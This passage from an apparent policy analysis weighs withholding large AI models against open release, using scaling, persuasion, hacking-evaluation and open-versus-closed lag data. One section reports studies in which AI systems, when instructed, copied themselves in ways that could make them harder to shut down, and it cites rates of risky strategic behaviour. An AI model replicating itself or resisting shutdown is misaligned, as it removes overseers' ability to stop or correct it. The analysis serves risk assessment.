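Only the two larger models succeeded on the harder tasks, which could be the beginning of a jump in capability. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that these tasks require the 27-billion-parameter model, but their evidence is two successes in 48 runs, both on the same task. If all four models were equally good, both successes would go to the larger pair by chance about a quarter of the time. On the easier tasks, the 4-billion model did better than the 9-billion one and slightly better than the 35-billion one.

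Moving to a newer generation improved results more than moving to a larger size. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model succeeded in 4 of the 12 harder runs, compared with 1 for its Qwen3.5 predecessor.

The records of individual runs suggest why size mattered so little. In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw, but it often failed to build a file that reached the flaw. In one task, 13 of 36 runs failed because every file they submitted began with the wrong byte, so the program rejected it immediately. One model submitted 27 such files before it corrected the error and succeeded, while another submitted 243 and never corrected it. Larger models may be better at catching such mistakes, but a newer small model, a better tool or a human who looks over the output could also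 catch them.

### Persuasion, self-replication and willingness to misbehave

A model's persuasiveness seems to depend only weakly on its size. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that the gains shrink as models grow. A later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested whole conversations about politics, using 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants. Post-training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. They concluded that these methods would probably increase AI's persuasive power more in the near future than larger models would.

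This weakens the case for closing only the largest model. Anyone can write a new prompt for an open model, and a group with modest resources can train it further. A developer worried about mass political manipulation would have to worry about its medium models too.

Self-replication concerns some researchers because a model that can copy itself may be harder to shut down. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) defines success as creating, without human help, a separate copy that works like the original and keeps running. The task sometimes takes more than 30 steps. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* and found that 11 of 32 AI systems could do it. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

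Pan and colleagues also found that more capable models were better at replicating themselves, but some models well below the sizes that companies withhold could already do it. A small model may even have an advantage outside the laboratory, because it can run on far more computers. The researchers instructed each system to replicate, so the results do not show that any of them would try on its own. They also do not show that a copy would survive if someone were trying to remove it.

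Larger models sometimes look safer when tests measure how often they misbehave rather than what they are able to do. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) measured how often models showed risky strategic behaviour. The rate was about 12 percentage points lower for gpt-oss-120b than for gpt-oss-20b. The rates for the Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 397 billion parameters differed by only 4 points, which could be chance. Both rates were below that of the older Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, by 37 and 41 points.

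Reflection ran a cleaner comparison while developing Beam, training a 100-billion-parameter model and a 501-billion-parameter model on the same safety data with the same method. The larger model wrongly refused about half as many harmless requests but was slightly worse at refusing harmful ones. Refusal behavior is of limited use in judging an open release, since an attacker with the weights can change it.

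### How tests can hide or exaggerate the effect of size

A change in test conditions can affect a model's score more than a change in size. Reasoning time is the clearest example. gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond when OpenAI set it to reason at length, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 67.1% with little reasoning. In one of Shanghai AI Lab's tests, turning on reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 47.1 to 84.7. Anyone who compares sizes has to test each model at the settings where it does best, or the result will mostly reflect the settings.

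Time limits can penalise large models because they run more slowly. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled the usual one-hour limit for this reason, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 at full precision still ran out of time in 7 of its 12 harder runs and succeeded in 4. When they compressed the same weights to make the model run faster, it succeeded in 8. At least two of the four extra successes depended on the higher speed.

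The largest models are the hardest to test thoroughly. Dombrowski and colleagues could not run their full set of experiments on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model with eight high-end GPUs. Wallace and colleagues note that they trained only gpt-oss to maximise its dangerous abilities, so they probably underestimated the abilities of rival models. If researchers give a small model this kind of training but test a large one without it, they will underestimate the difference between them.

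Saturation has a similar effect, because a test can't separate models once most of them get nearly everything right. In Meta's tests, Muse Glimmer came within three points of the far larger Kimi K3 on the WMDP biology questions. The Llama results could not have kept rising at the same steady rate, because they would have passed 100% after another five doublings.

A test can also be too hard. Every model scored zero without hints in OpenAI's network attack scenarios, so the scores could not be used to tell which models were closer to succeeding. A mixture of difficulties works better. Reflection used 50 hacking challenges from the security company Irregular. Most of the thirteen models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones, but each solved just one to six of the 14 hard ones. Only one model solved the single expert challenge.

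Scoring rules can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a virology question lists six statements and gives credit only if the model judges all of them correctly. A model that is right about each statement 80% of the time will get 26% of such questions right, and one that is right 90% of the time will get 53%. The score doubles although accuracy on each statement rose by only ten points, and a reader who saw only the scores might take this for a jump in ability.

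The questions may also have leaked into the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this can make a model appear more capable than it is, and that simple statistical shortcuts can solve some biological benchmarks. Leaks probably raise the scores of large models more, because they memorise more of the text that appears only once or twice in the training data. Part of the rise in scores with model size on a public test like WMDP could therefore come from memorisation of the test.

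Different laboratories can also get different results for the same model. Meta reported a score of 84.2% for Kimi K3 on the chemistry questions in WMDP. Reflection, which asked for an answer letter without letting the model reason first, reported 77%. In the Llama family, a 7-point gain takes two doublings of size, so scores from two companies' reports are a poor basis for comparing tiers.

### From test scores to real harm

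None of these tests measures whether a person with the model could do more harm than the same person without it. A high score is a reason for concern, but a model may not be able to remove the remaining obstacles, such as getting materials or learning to use laboratory equipment. The gap between test scores and real harm is narrower in hacking, because the model can carry out the attack itself. But Reflection points out that its hacking challenges, unlike real systems, had no active defenders.

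Reflection also ran a trial in which twenty people with no background in science or engineering had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and nobody carried them out.

People using the larger model, Kimi K3, scored 6.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for those using Beam, but one participant accounted for most of the gap. That person scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total, and without them the group's average would have been 1.1. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

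Both models had scored about twice the expert reference on the pathogen test, yet most of the novices who used them produced nothing of value. Either the test doesn't measure what novices lack, or the novices didn't know what to ask. If they didn't know what to ask, people with some training might get much more out of the same models, and the difference between a large model and a small one might then matter more. The one participant who scored 56 is a reason not to dismiss this possibility. A company worried about rare, extremely harmful attacks should care more about the best result in each group than about the average.

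A trial of this kind could test the first premise properly if it gave similar people the open and closed models from one family. Meta's 2024 study of attack planning came closest because it tested two sizes of Llama, but both models were open and are weak by 2026 standards. Reflection is in the early stages of trials in real laboratories, which it intends for models more capable than Beam.

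## How long a withheld size stays ahead

The third premise of the safety case is that no equally capable open model exists or will soon. A withheld model can lose its lead when another developer releases an open model that is just as capable, or when better training brings a much smaller open model up to the same level. On general benchmarks, the first has recently taken two to six months and the second roughly six to twelve. Open models are further behind on long hacking tasks, and small models have hardly improved at recalling rare facts.

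### Matching the best models on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run a model as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in practice, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

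Epoch AI's own data give some support to this warning. The table shows how long small models took to match three leading closed models on GPQA Diamond's science questions and in Arena's public votes.

| Closed model | Time to match it on GPQA Diamond | Time to match it on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 10 months | 12 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 6 months | 10 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 7 months, to within a point | more than 8 months |

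Small models took longer to catch up in human preference votes than on the science test. The gap closed no faster in a more recent case. Gemma 4 31B matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond in April 2026, a little over a year after Google launched the closed model.

### Estimating the delay from parameter counts

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly small models improve for their size. They define a model's capability density as:

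density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a reference model from a fixed series would need to match its score. Density is that count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 3-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months on reasoning benchmarks.

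If density doubles in 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves in the same time. The wait until a small model catches up is then:

T = 3.5 months × log₂(N_large / N_small)

Going from 400 billion parameters to 30 billion takes 3.7 halvings, or about 13 months. The next table also gives the wait if each halving took six months.

| Size of the large model | Wait for a 30-billion-parameter match, halving every 3.5 months | Wait, halving every 6 months |
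|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 13 months | 22 months |
| 816 billion (Muse Spark Open) | 17 months | 29 months |
| 2.4 trillion (Qwen3.8-Max) | 22 months | 38 months |

These figures are rough. The largest reference model that Xiao and colleagues trained had only 0.8 billion parameters, so any claim about a model with hundreds of billions is a long extrapolation. The formula can be checked against GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that size. If it is right, the formula predicts that a 27-billion-parameter model would take 21 months to catch up, but Gemma 2 27B passed GPT-4 on both tests after 12 months.

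A 3.5-month halving time means a given score takes about 11 times fewer parameters each year, and other measures of efficiency show a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, though part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers rather than better training.

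### Rare facts still need a large model

All these trends come from ordinary benchmarks and don't apply to every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on factual knowledge. If the densing law held for facts, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

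A 400-billion-parameter model leads a 30-billion one by about 17 points on the paper's fitted trend. Even if the tiny improvement over time is real, models of the smaller size would need more than ten years to close that gap, compared with the 13 months given by the formula above.

An overall score can hide such a lead. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba's closed model scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2. On a separate test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen scored 14 and Gemini scored 33.

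A weapon that depends on obscure facts could therefore stay out of reach of small models for much longer than the benchmark trend implies, unless someone supplies the facts through search or extra training. The trend may also be a poor predictor of when small models could carry out long attacks, because the benchmarks behind the densing law consist of exam questions and short programs. A small model trained specifically for hacking might match the withheld model at it sooner than the trend implies, since the trend is based on general-purpose models.

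### Qwen3.6-27B against Qwen3.5-397B

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B in February 2026 and Qwen3.6-27B about nine weeks later. Alibaba Cloud says the small model beat the large one on every major coding benchmark. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, notes that the large model is an 807-gigabyte download and the small one is 55.6 gigabytes. He ran a compressed version of the small model that was 16.8 gigabytes. Mirai, which publishes another compressed version, reproduces Alibaba's scores.

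| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 77.2 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2 | 53.5 | 35.7 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.3 | 71.3 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6 | 59.3 | 42.9 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| SkillsBench | 27.2 | 48.2 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 45.3 |

The formula would have predicted a wait of almost 14 months, but that comparison makes progress look faster than it was, because the large model's lead was already small on some tests. On the three SWE-bench tests, the older Qwen3.5-27B was within about a point of it. The large gains were on Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, where the 27-billion-parameter size improved by 18 and 21 points in one generation.

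The size gap is also less dramatic than it appears, because Qwen3.5-397B uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. The smaller model takes far less memory but does about 60% more arithmetic per token.

Gemma 4 31B did much worse. It matched the leading models of early 2025 on science questions, but on SWE-bench Verified it scored 29 points below Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Qwen3.6-27B is smaller than Gemma and came within four points of Claude, so small models can manage long tasks. Google's training choices are a likelier explanation for Gemma's score than its size.

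Muse Glimmer's score of 51.2 on SWE-bench Pro is about level with Qwen3.5-397B's and six points below Claude Opus 4.5's, although the companies' test setups aren't strictly comparable. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Glimmer beat both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B on half of about two dozen benchmarks. Alibaba and Meta chose the tests in these comparisons, and neither company's coding scores would show a large model's advantage in rare knowledge.

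### The lag between open and closed models

A withheld model's lead ends as soon as anyone releases the weights of an equally capable model of any size, which can happen before a small model catches up.

Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models available from January to May 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Raschka calculated the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The hacking figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry.

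| Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 6 months |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days at release |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| A long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Hacking overall | GLM-5.3 (October 2026 estimate) | 6 to 7 months |

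General estimates of the lag depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI got its four-month average by repeatedly resampling the benchmark scores and counting an open model as level if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. An open model can pass that test even if it is probably a little worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

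The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because developers tune them to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't release all of their best models. The estimate therefore compares open models only with the closed models that companies have released, and their unreleased models may be well ahead of those.

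These lags apply to models at the frontier, and a withheld model that isn't among the best loses its lead sooner. Alibaba launched its closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on 20 April 2026, the same day Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI scores Qwen3.6-Max-Preview at 150.2 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, so Alibaba's model may never have been ahead. Muse Spark scored 155.1, 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances by about 14 points a year, so this lead amounts to about three months. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons, and Kan and colleagues judged Muse Spark to be behind Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks.

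### Hacking over many steps

On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had gained ground by mid-2026. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, but AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

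The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into exploits, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 flaws on average.

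Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations. An attacker can partly make up for unreliability with more attempts, which are cheap. In AISI's tests, a run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI compares the models at the same number of tokens, so its comparison doesn't count the extra attempts that a lower price allows. But the simulated network had no defenders, and an attacker facing real ones may not get ten attempts.

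### How much another open release adds

By the end of October 2026, anyone could download Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4. Releasing another equally capable model adds much less risk than releasing the first did. A developer that withholds such a model for safety now has to explain what the model can do that the others can't.

A new open model may still add a lot of risk, because models with similar general scores can differ in a dangerous skill. One that turned half of those 41 flaws into full exploits would add considerable risk, even if it were no better than Kimi K3 at anything else. A 30-billion-parameter model that only matched Kimi K3 at hacking would also add risk, because it would run on a single graphics card.

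Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose every developer is willing to open a model at most two months ahead of the best open one. Six such releases in a row can advance the public's capabilities by up to a year, though each developer can truthfully say that it added little.

Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights to complete safety work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.2 was already open, so a well-funded group could have attempted the same post-training. The delay therefore hindered ordinary criminals more than groups with skilled engineers and plenty of chips.

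### Whether months of delay are useful

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has the same capabilities without safeguards. Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had already made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. That argument was premature, since Kimi K3 still fell well short of the best closed models a month later. But a lead of four to seven months is short, so defenders should plan for its end.

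Defenders may not be using the time well. Aspen Digital finds that new frontier models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not the fixing of them. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws with a closed model. If they fix 100 a month, a seven-month lead leaves 300 open when attackers get an equal model. If they fix ten a month, it leaves 930. Extending the lead from four months to seven lets the faster team fix 300 more flaws and the slower team 30 more.

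A fix also doesn't protect users until it reaches them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find many flaws but are slow to get the fixes to users could show attackers what to exploit.

Another objection is that few defenders get the preparation time. ORF Middle East points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that nobody drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that open systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital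 cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Papadatos's point is a good reason not to give attackers and defenders a powerful tool on the same day. But a hospital that takes years to update its systems won't be ready after four months. For such an organisation, delay mostly helps by postponing some attacks, which is worthwhile but ends when the open model arrives. Lasting benefits depend on software makers and large service providers, who can repair a product for thousands of slow customers at once.

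### Why the gap closes

Trend data show how fast open and small models catch up, but they can't show why, and the effect of withholding a model depends on the reason. Not selling API access could extend a developer's lead if rivals catch up by training on the model's outputs, but it would make little difference if they catch up through their own research.

There is some evidence for several causes of the apparent gain in efficiency. Epoch AI finds that developers of open models have roughly tripled training data per active parameter each year since 2022, so part of the gain comes from training small models for longer. GLM-5.3 improved through post-training alone. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by the pruning and distillation methods of 2024 usually had a lower density than the originals, which is evidence against distillation being the main source of the early trend.

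Distillation may matter more now. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at exploits fits the accusation. A model trained on a protected API's answers might well lack skills that the API refuses to demonstrate. But K3 might equally lack them because Moonshot never trained for them, and a graph of scores over time would look the same in both cases.

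The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. If Moonshot and Z.ai withheld the weights of their next models, the gap between open and closed models would widen within months, even if Chinese laboratories were improving as fast as before.
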